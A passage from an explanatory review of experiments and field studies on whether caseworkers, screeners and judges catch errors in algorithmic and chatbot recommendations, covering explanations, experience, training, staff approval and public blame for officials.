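Participants in the experiment did not have to explain their decisions to anyone. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study accountability, although they present training and the choice of algorithm as ways to increase it. The scores measure whether people reached the right answer, which matters to an ombudsman but is only part of giving an account. The data does support one of the paper's practical suggestions, which is to have a second person review decisions. In no case were most of the decisions wrong, so the mistakes were spread across people, and a second reviewer would often have caught what the first one missed.

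### What happens across many experiments

A single experiment with students can't settle whether explanations help. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, people sorted cases into categories, and researchers compared those who received AI advice with an explanation to those who received either no advice or the same kind of advice without an explanation.

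Haag expressed the differences in standard deviations so that studies with different tasks could be compared. AI advice with explanations raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (4,589 participants, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with AI advice alone (7,706 participants, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice rather than the explanations. In the immigration experiment, one standard deviation within a group was about 2.9 cases, so a gain of 0.09 would equal roughly a quarter of a case out of 30.

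The gain from explanations may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in the few with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduces the overall estimate to 0.07, which is no longer significant.

Haag compared explanations that list influential features, give examples of similar cases, or present counterfactuals. Feature lists had the largest average effect (0.11) and counterfactuals the smallest (−0.02), but chance could easily produce differences of this size. Haag suspects that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type, which would help explain why results vary so much between studies.

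In the immigration experiment, the advantage of business rules over machine learning was 0.40 standard deviations, more than four times the average gain from an explanation. The business rules may have been unusually good explanations, since they were exact and written in terms of the law that participants had to apply. Other differences between the two conditions, and luck in a small sample, could also explain why the advantage was so much larger than average.

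### Accepting more of everything

Haag's analysis measures only accuracy, which doesn't separate accepting right advice from rejecting wrong advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues measured both in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right in 75% of cases. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

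Some participants also saw a written explanation of the advice. Some saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. In principle, people can see when these two verdicts disagree and know to be careful.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
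| Advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations improved accuracy slightly, raising the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. Averaged over the groups, acceptance of correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw explanations were more willing to agree with the AI, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right, but they were no better at finding its mistakes.

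The separate verdicts were supposed to help people question the AI, but they also made participants less likely to reject wrong advice, cutting the rejection rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. When the verdicts conflicted, participants largely carried on as before. When the verdicts matched, participants took the agreement as confirmation, even though Mishra and colleagues had arranged the cases so that matching verdicts were no more reliable than conflicting ones. Agreement may well be a good sign in ordinary use, so this part of the result depends on how the researchers chose the cases.

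All four groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. Participants overrode about 31% of the recommendations, and more than two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An explanation that reduces such overrides helps a buyer who only wants accurate prices, but it would not help claimants whose cases a government program gets wrong.

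*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, reports a similar result from an experiment on job applications. In the experiment, 218 people assessed six applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Participants moved further away from the wrong scores than from the accurate ones, so they had some sense of the errors. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but participants who received them moved less far from the wrong scores, which left the underrated applicants worse off.

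### How good accuracy can hide a failing check

The earlier imaginary caseworker decided 82.5% of 1,000 claims correctly, accepting 90% of the program's 850 right recommendations and 60% of its 150 wrong ones. Suppose the agency adds a fluent explanation to every recommendation and the caseworker becomes more agreeable, so that *a* rises to 0.95 and *b* to 0.90. The new accuracy is

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.8225

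or about 82%. In a management report the explanations would seem to have done no harm. But of the 150 wrong recommendations, the caseworker used to catch 60 and now catches 15, so 135 take effect instead of 90. Meanwhile the caseworker wrongly rejects about 43 right recommendations instead of 85, which is why the total hardly moves.

In general, a change in *a* and a change in *b* cancel out when

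change in *b* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × change in *a*

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are right. At 85%, each extra point of *a* makes up for nearly six extra points of *b*. At 95% it makes up for 19. The better the program, the less an accuracy figure reveals about whether anyone is still checking it. In the used-car experiment the ratio was three to one, so accuracy would have held steady even if explanations had lowered the rejection of wrong advice by 14 percentage points.

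For the same reason, Haag's small average gain of 0.09 standard deviations does not show that explanations help people catch errors. The gain could come from people who catch a few more errors, or from people who catch fewer errors but override good advice less often. A forum that wants to know whether explanations have improved human review should ask the agency for *a* and *b* separately.

### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

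The different results make more sense if reading a recommendation and checking it are separate tasks. Suppose the caseworker in the housing benefit case believes that 15% of flags are wrong, and would spend up to an hour to avoid wrongly stopping someone's benefit. Checking a flag is then worth up to nine minutes (15% of an hour), provided the check would reveal the error. If reading the whole file takes 20 minutes, the caseworker will accept the flag without checking it.

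An explanation can change this calculation in two ways. It might point to the wage record behind the flag, so that the caseworker needs only four minutes to see whether the record belongs to the right person. Checking is then worth the time, which helps a claimant who was wrongly flagged. Or the explanation might only make the flag sound convincing, and lower the caseworker's suspicion from 15% to 5%. A check is then worth only three minutes, so the caseworker would skip even the four-minute one, and the explanation would harm a wrongly flagged claimant.

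*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar argument about the effort of verification. If an AI solves a maze and draws its path, anyone can check the path by following it with a finger. The drawing is a good explanation because checking a solution takes much less effort than finding one. But a path that runs through a wall shows only that this answer is wrong, not that the maze has no solution. Similarly, a wage record that belongs to somebody else would discredit the flag without proving that the claim was in order.

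The paper also considers a maze in which an AI recommends one of three exits. It predicts that showing people a path to the recommended exit would not help them enough, because they would still have to work out the routes to the other two, while showing the shortest paths to all three would let them compare. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a caseworker would benefit from seeing the strongest evidence for continuing payments as well as for stopping them.

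Explanations of real predictions seldom allow this kind of check. If a program flags a claim and lists "two changes of bank account" and "recent move" as its main reasons, the caseworker can confirm in a minute that both are true but still not know whether the claim is fraudulent. Confirming them may even make the flag seem more convincing. The visible business rules in the immigration experiment were closer to the maze, because participants could compare a rule with the law and the input data with the application.

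People also have to look at an explanation before it can help or mislead them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this assumption was wrong. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants looked at the explanations and said they valued them, but accepted recommendations about as often as before. The study describes the explanation as a "reassurance cue", something people glance at for comfort without weighing it as evidence.

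### What happened when officials saw explanations

Most of these experiments used members of the public with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. From October 2019 to June 2020, the counsellors used a machine-learning model that rated how likely newly registered people were to still be out of work a year later. They could keep the rating or replace it with their own. The 79 counsellors at three job centres also received explanations, while the 77 at three others did not. The researchers later checked who had remained unemployed.

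Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature that clashed with their existing beliefs. For example, the model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, which a counsellor might find hard to accept. Wan and colleagues think that such a clash draws counsellors' attention to the disputed feature and away from the rest of the person's file. An explanation can therefore lead to worse decisions even when it doesn't persuade anyone.

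The design of the explanations may have contributed. When the model rated someone as high risk, the screen listed the six features that had most increased the risk, and when it rated someone as low risk, the six that had most reduced it. For people in the middle, it listed three of each. Unlike the display with paths to every exit, the screen showed a counsellor who doubted a high rating no features that lowered the risk.

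This trial is better evidence about officials than any of the online experiments, because the counsellors were deciding about real people. Its main weakness is that the researchers randomised job centres rather than individual counsellors. With only six centres, differences in local management or clientele could be mistaken for an effect of the explanations.

Police officers in the Netherlands seem to have been harder to influence. In an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen) found that explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the system's recommendations. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement, much as the child protection teams in Douglas County did with risk scores. If officers decide mainly by comparing the advice with their intuition, an explanation won't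 make them accept the advice blindly, but it also won't help them when the advice and their intuition are wrong in the same way.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a different reaction among Dutch citizens. In two experiments, any form of explanation increased their trust in a police system's recommendations. The study suggests that people may appreciate the effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. Trust that rises regardless of content can't help anyone tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

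### Choosing explanations by what staff prefer

Asking caseworkers which explanations work may mislead an agency, because people can prefer explanations that are less useful for catching errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether plates of food exceeded a certain fat content, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed similar plates with known fat content. Participants trusted and preferred the list of ingredients, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors when shown similar plates.

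This is some evidence against the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check. In one example the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon, and anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. Evidently, people don't always check an explanation even when they could. The similar plates may have worked better because participants had to draw their own conclusion from them, whereas the list gave them one.

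In another version of the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and they preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. A supplier could truthfully tell an agency that users like its explanations and can predict what the program will do, but neither fact would show that the explanations help caseworkers catch more mistakes.

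An agency that already mixes closed files with known answers into the ordinary workload could directly test whether explanations help, at fairly low cost. It could show an explanation with a random half of those files and compare how many wrong recommendations caseworkers reject in each half. The test would need to use the explanations the program actually produces for its wrong recommendations, however plausible they sound, because caseworkers will see explanations like these when the program is wrong in real cases.

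## Whether experience protects caseworkers from wrong advice

In the immigration experiment by Janssen and colleagues, experienced participants decided more cases correctly but showed no special ability to spot bad suggestions. This gives little support to the argument agencies often make in response to worries about deference, that trained staff who have handled housing benefit for ten years will notice a flag that makes no sense, whether or not the screen explains it.

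Experience can mean several kinds of knowledge, each useful for catching different mistakes. The caseworker who saw the flag on the woman's claim might know the law, for example that a loan from a relative doesn't count as income; might know her case, having seen payslips that the program never used; or might know the tool's faults, for example that it mixes up people who share a name and a date of birth. Time in the job doesn't teach all three equally, since ten years of applying benefit rules won't teach a caseworker how a program installed last spring goes wrong.

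### Food-assistance rules in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles knew California's food-assistance rules. They worked for nonprofit organisations, not the state, and helped people apply for food assistance and other programmes. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers asked them not to look anything up. The topics came from errors that trained government eligibility workers had made in real cases.

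A control group of 31 caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. Gosciak and colleagues had collected correct and incorrect answers from language models beforehand, choosing the most plausible incorrect ones. This let them set the share of correct suggestions anywhere between 53% and 100%, so the results don't depend on how good a particular model was in 2025.

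Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot got 57.1% right when the chatbot was right 53% to 73% of the time, 73.2% when it was right 80% to 93% of the time, and 76.3% when it was right at least 96% of the time.

These averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, grouped by how well the control group did on them.

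| Questions | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Correct with no chatbot | Correct with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easy questions, where knowledge should have protected caseworkers most. Accuracy on these questions fell from 75% to about 30%, a drop that Gosciak and colleagues round to two-thirds. Random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least three in five of the caseworkers who would have known the answer gave a wrong one instead.

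Only four questions were easy, and the researchers labelled them easy because the control group did well on them, which probably makes the 75% a little too high. Neither problem is likely to explain a drop of 45 points. Everyone in the control group answered the same three questions. On each of two of these, about 70% were right, compared with no more than 30% of caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the drop either. About 37% of participants failed a check that they were reading closely, but among those who passed, accuracy on the easy questions still fell from 79% to 24%.

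Four questions depended on a detail of the client's situation, such as age or disability. Caseworkers got 33% of these right on their own and 7% when given a wrong suggestion. Agencies keep people in the process partly to handle such details.

Years of experience made no significant difference to accuracy among the caseworkers who saw suggestions. The estimated change was −0.4 percentage points per extra year (95% confidence interval about −1.3 to 0.5), so five more years would probably add no more than about 2.5 points. But these figures cover all the questions, and Gosciak and colleagues don't report whether experienced caseworkers rejected more of the wrong suggestions. Half the participants had three years' experience or less, and they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work, so the experiment can't rule out that an official with twenty years on a single benefit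 would do much better.

The caseworkers also didn't know how reliable their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy, made afterwards, were almost unrelated to the true figure (a correlation of 0.04). Those who thought their chatbot was accurate scored higher, but only because nearly every chatbot in the experiment was more accurate than the caseworkers were on their own.

### Why better advice stopped helping

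Caseworkers became more accurate as the chatbots improved, but their accuracy began to lag noticeably behind the chatbots' once the chatbots were right about 80% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers could have scored at least 96%, about 20 points more than they did, by copying every suggestion from the best chatbots. On hard questions, even a chatbot that was always right raised caseworkers' accuracy only from 22% to 65%.

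Much of this follows from the way caseworkers used the suggestions. They said they followed about 70% of them, and how often they agreed with a chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality. Across all the questions in the experiment, they answered about 79% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 19% when it was wrong. If *p* is again the share of suggestions that are right, then roughly

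final accuracy = 0.79·*p* + 0.19·(1 − *p*)

Caseworkers who use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time are right about 67% of the time, 13 percentage points below the chatbot. With a perfect chatbot, they are right 79% of the time, 21 points below the chatbot's accuracy.

The gap is well established, but the leveling off in accuracy is less certain. Caseworkers' accuracy rose by 3.1 points between the middle group of chatbots and the best group, whereas the earlier rate of improvement would have added seven or eight. Because there were only 17 people in the middle group and 51 in the top one, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is about −4 to 10 points. Caseworkers' accuracy may have kept rising steadily, but more slowly than the chatbots' accuracy.

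The company Nava has built a real chatbot for caseworkers like these, and it got 85% of the experiment's questions right. By the formula, caseworkers answering 1,000 questions with a chatbot that accurate would make about 180 errors after right suggestions and about 120 after wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues therefore consider unused good advice the bigger problem as chatbots improve. That makes sense for a charity that wants its clients to get accurate answers. An ombudsman would probably be more troubled by the 120 errors after wrong suggestions, because the caseworkers would have got some of those questions right alone.

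### Screeners who could check the records

Older, more encouraging evidence from Allegheny County concerns knowledge of the case. Call screeners on the county's child abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate, and since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because of a technical fault. Database queries had returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so the program treated those events as if they had never happened. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to examine how screeners respond to wrong scores.

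Screeners were good at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they ordered investigations for almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

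Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. They were somewhat more sceptical of mistaken labels, but still investigated 57% of the reports that had the label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports that had it. The protection was therefore weakest for people who were wrongly flagged, like the woman whose payment stopped.

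The screeners had heard or read the original allegation and could open the county's records, where the missing history was still visible. They apparently corrected individual scores without discovering that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have found the fault if the screen had displayed the data behind each score. But they add that it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, and so made them more vulnerable to the fault.

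The screeners could have achieved the same results by ignoring the score, but their behaviour did change when the tool arrived, with investigations of reports in the mandatory range rising from 58% to 71%. A more serious limitation is that the fault lowered scores by erasing a family's history, so the families scored too low had warning signs on file. Screeners may find it much harder to correct a score when the records are empty or wrong.

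*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied the same tool and concluded that screeners had made its effects less unequal. *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with corrected data from the county. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners using the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

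The difference arises partly because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of more families of both races. But the gap also shrinks in relative terms. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16% more likely under the screeners. More importantly, the gap had been 7.8 points before the tool existed. The screeners reduced disparities only compared with a fully automated policy that the county never adopted, and otherwise worked much as they had before.

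A smaller gap doesn't show that the screeners' decisions were more often correct. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was better.

Most of the screeners were trying to understand each family's situation, not to reduce disparities, according to a 2022 post about the study by the research group GroupLens. One saw no reason to count a parent's prison sentence from ten years earlier. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, by contrast, access to the score itself reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children.

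A British social worker used the same kind of knowledge to catch a language model's error. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services. One described a colleague in social work who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the interviewee said that if the social worker had not read it, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan.

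The story is second-hand, and it can't show how often staff catch such errors, since nobody can report a wrong summary that everyone missed. The social worker was able to catch this one because the original assessment was there to compare with the summary. A colleague who later read only the summary would not have had that check.

The Los Angeles caseworkers could check a confidently worded paragraph only against their memory of the rule, while the Allegheny screeners had a separate source of evidence on another screen. This may explain the different results better than any difference in expertise. Researchers could test this by repeating the Los Angeles experiment and giving half the caseworkers the policy manual.

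### Drafting questions in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Colorado's labour department with adjudicators experienced in deciding unemployment insurance claims. When a worker resigns over safety and the employer gives a different account, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both of them. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions. They trained it on questionnaires from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, so in effect it offered other staff an imitation of those colleagues' questions.

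Eight adjudicators used the tool on past claims in alternate weeks and worked without it in the others, producing 788 drafts. Members of the department's quality assurance team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which had been written with the tool.

The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8), and did not significantly improve quality (p = 0.37). Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. They sent 22% of the tool's drafts unedited and almost never discarded one completely. The reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's originals, so the adjudicators' edits added value. The tool helped them finish simple claims quickly, but on complicated ones the editing took up the time the draft had saved.

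Magesh and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance. But they did not plant any errors, so the trial can't show how many the adjudicators would have caught. Adjudicators may have left a draft unedited because it was good. The trial shows that experienced officials can use their knowledge of a case to improve ordinary advice, which is easier than noticing that plausible advice is wrong.

The tool may also have reduced differences between adjudicators. Two of them said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote without it, and their work caught up with their colleagues'. But this evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers singled out by their survey answers, not their years of service. The result is worth testing in a larger trial but is too weak to justify buying a tool.

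The trial also suggests that experienced staff need favourable conditions. Reviewers compared the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without the tool with those the department had originally sent in the same cases, and preferred the new ones by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because researchers were watching. They also had no backlog. If that explains the difference, an agency can't rely on its staff's expertise without also giving them time to use it.

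### Why staff approval misled

All eight Colorado adjudicators called the tool useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two sometimes. A staff survey, which is a common way to evaluate such systems, would therefore have supported adopting the tool. So would a comparison of the tool's drafts with the department's old questionnaires, since reviewers preferred the tool's version in 54% of comparisons and the old one in 31%. Only the comparison with the same adjudicators working unaided showed that the tool did not measurably improve speed or average quality.

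Staff may have been reporting a real benefit, such as the relief of not starting from a blank page. But they can't easily judge how much time the tool saved, because nobody handles the same claim both with and without it. A draft that appears in seconds is also easier to notice than several extra minutes of editing. Only half of the adjudicators thought the tool saved time. The group may also have been unusually receptive, since the department chose participants partly for their interest in the project.

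Caseworkers' approval of a tool is an even worse guide to its errors. In Los Angeles, three-quarters of the caseworkers with a chatbot found it very or extremely helpful, and none said it was not helpful at all. Yet 26 of these 94 caseworkers had a chatbot that was wrong on at least a quarter of the questions. The most dangerous mistakes are the ones caseworkers don't notice, and these can't lower their rating of the tool.

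### Training and the loss of skill

Training might teach caseworkers where a tool fails if experience doesn't. None of these studies tested training, but they suggest what a course would need to include.

The people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that staff in British local government mostly get no formal training in AI, although 95% of councils were using or exploring generative AI in 2025. Staff teach themselves or copy colleagues, sometimes in secret. One interviewee described a council's AI policy as full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

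The Los Angeles experiment suggests that caseworkers don't learn a tool's faults just by using it, at least over 45 questions. Those with poor chatbots did not become noticeably more sceptical as they went along, and the best predictor of whether they would accept a suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. They never found out which suggestions had been wrong. Feedback in real offices isn't much better, because caseworkers may learn of a mistake only months later on appeal, or never.

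A course on a tool's faults would therefore have to show staff real mistakes and tell them the right answers. Somebody has to find the faults first, and Allegheny County learned of its distorted scores only after screeners had been using them. Without such information, staff may guess at what is wrong with a score, as several caseworkers did in the Douglas County meetings. A general warning that the tool can be wrong is a poor substitute. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found little benefit from warnings, and that they may also make people distrust good advice.

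Loss of skill is harder to study because it might take years. The Allegheny screeners had learned to read raw case records before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would catch as many errors. A new screener has always had a score beside the allegation and may get less practice in judging risk without one. Spatola's research on people who received direct answers from an AI system supports this concern, and one British interviewee fears that AI is eroding critical thinking, but neither source measures what happens to officials over a career.

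An agency could measure this with its own recruits. It could randomly assign half of them to work without the tool for their first six months, and a year later give everyone the same closed files with some wrong recommendations mixed in. If early practice protects people, the group that started without the tool should catch more of the errors. That group would, however, miss whatever help the tool would have given them during those six months.

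That drawback could be substantial, because new staff may benefit most. Magesh and colleagues expect tools like theirs to be most useful when a surge of claims forces an agency to hire many inexperienced adjudicators at once. The work takes a long time to learn, and they mention a Californian adjudicator who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. But they trained their tool on questionnaires that experienced people had written unaided. If the next generation of adjudicators only edits the tool's drafts, the agency may have fewer experts to check the tool and fewer independent examples for training its replacement.

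## Whether officials feel responsible and whether the public blames them

A caseworker with the knowledge and time to check a flag also needs a reason to check it, such as feeling responsible for the decision or expecting to answer for it. Cummings's "moral buffer" predicts that officials will feel that the computer decided. Elish's "moral crumple zone" predicts that the public will blame the officials anyway. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions, but mostly on people who are not officials.

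### Handing responsibility to the software

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people recruited online judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw a machine-learning model's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw an explanation of how each feature of the car had affected the model's answer. The researchers tampered with the input data so that the model was right only half the time.

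Over the 12 cars, participants made an average of one harmful switch, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and 0.6 helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Afterwards they rated how transparent and how competent the AI had seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated the links between these ratings and the switches. In the table, 0.50 would mean that when the first item is one standard deviation higher, the second tends to be half a standard deviation higher.

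| Link | Size |
|---|---|
| Explanation shown → AI seems transparent | 0.19 |
| AI seems transparent → trust in its competence | 0.80 |
| AI seems transparent → responsibility placed on the AI | 0.66 |
| Trust in its competence → harmful switches | 0.27 |
| Responsibility placed on the AI → harmful switches | 0.33 |
| AI seems transparent → harmful switches, with trust and responsibility held constant | −0.26 |

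Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives indirect effects of about 0.21 through trust and 0.22 through responsibility. Together these outweigh the direct reduction of 0.26, so people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches overall (0.17). They also made more helpful switches (0.17), but neither trust nor responsibility significantly predicted these.

The link from responsibility to harmful switches is consistent with a moral buffer. But the experiment randomised only the explanations, and their effects were weak. The published correlations imply that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches than the others (p ≈ 0.14) and placed slightly more responsibility on the AI (p ≈ 0.16), but both differences could be due to chance. The direct reduction in harmful switches appears only after controlling for trust and responsibility. Since ratings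 of transparency and trust were closely related (a correlation of 0.77), this result depends on the minority of people who rated the two differently.

Causation could also run in the opposite direction for the other links, because participants filled in the questionnaire after the task. Someone who had changed four answers to match the AI might reasonably say that it had contributed a lot to the outcome.

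Even if the links are causal, the task limits how far the findings apply to government. Nobody lost money when a participant misjudged a car, and participants were never asked to justify their answers or told which were wrong. A caseworker's name may be on the letter that stops someone's rent money, which could make the decision feel much more personal. Handling two hundred flags a week could make it feel less personal. An agency would also be unlikely to keep a program that did no better than chance.

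If people want software to carry a moral burden for them, they should be most willing to delegate unpleasant decisions. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested this with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany, who chose whether to let an algorithm decide whom to promote or, in other cases, whom to dismiss. Participants tended to delegate dismissals more readily, but this depended heavily on whether they could test the algorithm first and how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. Their general reluctance to use an algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame. The experiment recorded participants' choices but not their reasons, so the tendency to delegate dismissals is only indirect evidence of blame avoidance.

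### A judge who released a dangerous driver

Some legal scholars expect fear of blame to push officials towards following an algorithm's recommendation. If a defendant reoffends, a judge who followed the risk score can point to it, but a score the judge rejected is evidence that there was a warning. Researchers in the United States tested this on representative samples of the public in 2021 and 2022. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. They rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

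The first round had 2,765 respondents. Some read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison, so the judge had either followed or rejected the advice. Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 0.8 points more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 0.5 points more. The difference between following and rejecting was not significant, nor was the difference between advice from a person and advice from a program. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less.

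These effects are small, and in a second round with 1,423 people they shrank and were no longer significant. The safest reading is that the algorithm did not shield the judge from blame. One possible reason, from the second round, is that respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and those who said so blamed the judge more. This accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, although that extra blame was only around a quarter of a point.

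Blame also varied around the average among people who read that the judge had overruled the algorithm. Those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. Members of a forum may therefore differ widely in how much they blame an official who overrides a flag.

Officials' expectations about blame can still affect their decisions when those expectations are wrong. In a study of Kentucky bail decisions, Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised the chance of a lenient decision by about 50% in borderline cases, and suggested that judges expected to receive less blame for a bad outcome if they had followed the recommendation. If the survey results hold outside surveys, those judges were wrong about the public, but they may have been right about their colleagues or the local newspaper, whose reactions nobody measured.

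The experiments are a poor test of the moral crumple zone, because the judge in the story had full control over the decision. Testing Elish's idea would require an official who has ten minutes per file and a supervisor who discourages overrides. The story also covers only one kind of mistake, releasing a dangerous person. The public may judge an official differently for stopping an honest woman's payment, as the caseworker did.

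### When the decision looks prejudiced

In *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it*, participants read about decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, where the results seemed biased. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had provided input, and advice from a person reduced responsibility by about as much.

Both sets of experiments therefore found that people treat an algorithm much like a human adviser, but their results differ on whether having an adviser reduces blame for the decision-maker. One possible explanation is that bias raises a question about motive. If a recruiter who rejected every Black applicant had followed a score, the score offers an explanation other than prejudice. A judge who misjudged a drunk driver is not suspected of malice, so following an algorithm cannot reduce that suspicion. *Algorithmic Discrimination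 Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* similarly argues that people are less outraged when a company discriminates through an algorithm because they see less prejudice behind it, and that they are also less likely to find the company legally liable.

Using an algorithm does not seem to reduce the blame that public bodies receive. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held a public organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by its staff. They held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside supplier had. This gives an agency a reason to outsource, especially if it is self-interested in the way Cofone and Strandburg describe. The finding also points to a gap in the other experiments,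 which ask about the person who made the decision. The public might excuse a caseworker for a biased score and still hold the agency fully responsible for using it.

People may also react to government algorithms without blaming anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of tax administration, welfare approvals and bail decisions. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, and others had AI doing it and listed the benefits. On seven-point scales, reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the feeling of losing control over government decisions from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description added that AI decisions might be hard to challenge, the feeling of lost control rose to 5.36 and trust fell below its level when officials did the work.

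The survey did not measure blame, and its respondents were reacting to problems the researchers had just described to them. Still, it suggests that the public cares whether a forum exists. Someone who sees no way to challenge a stopped payment may be angry with the government in general without any official having to answer for it.

### Whether having to answer makes people check

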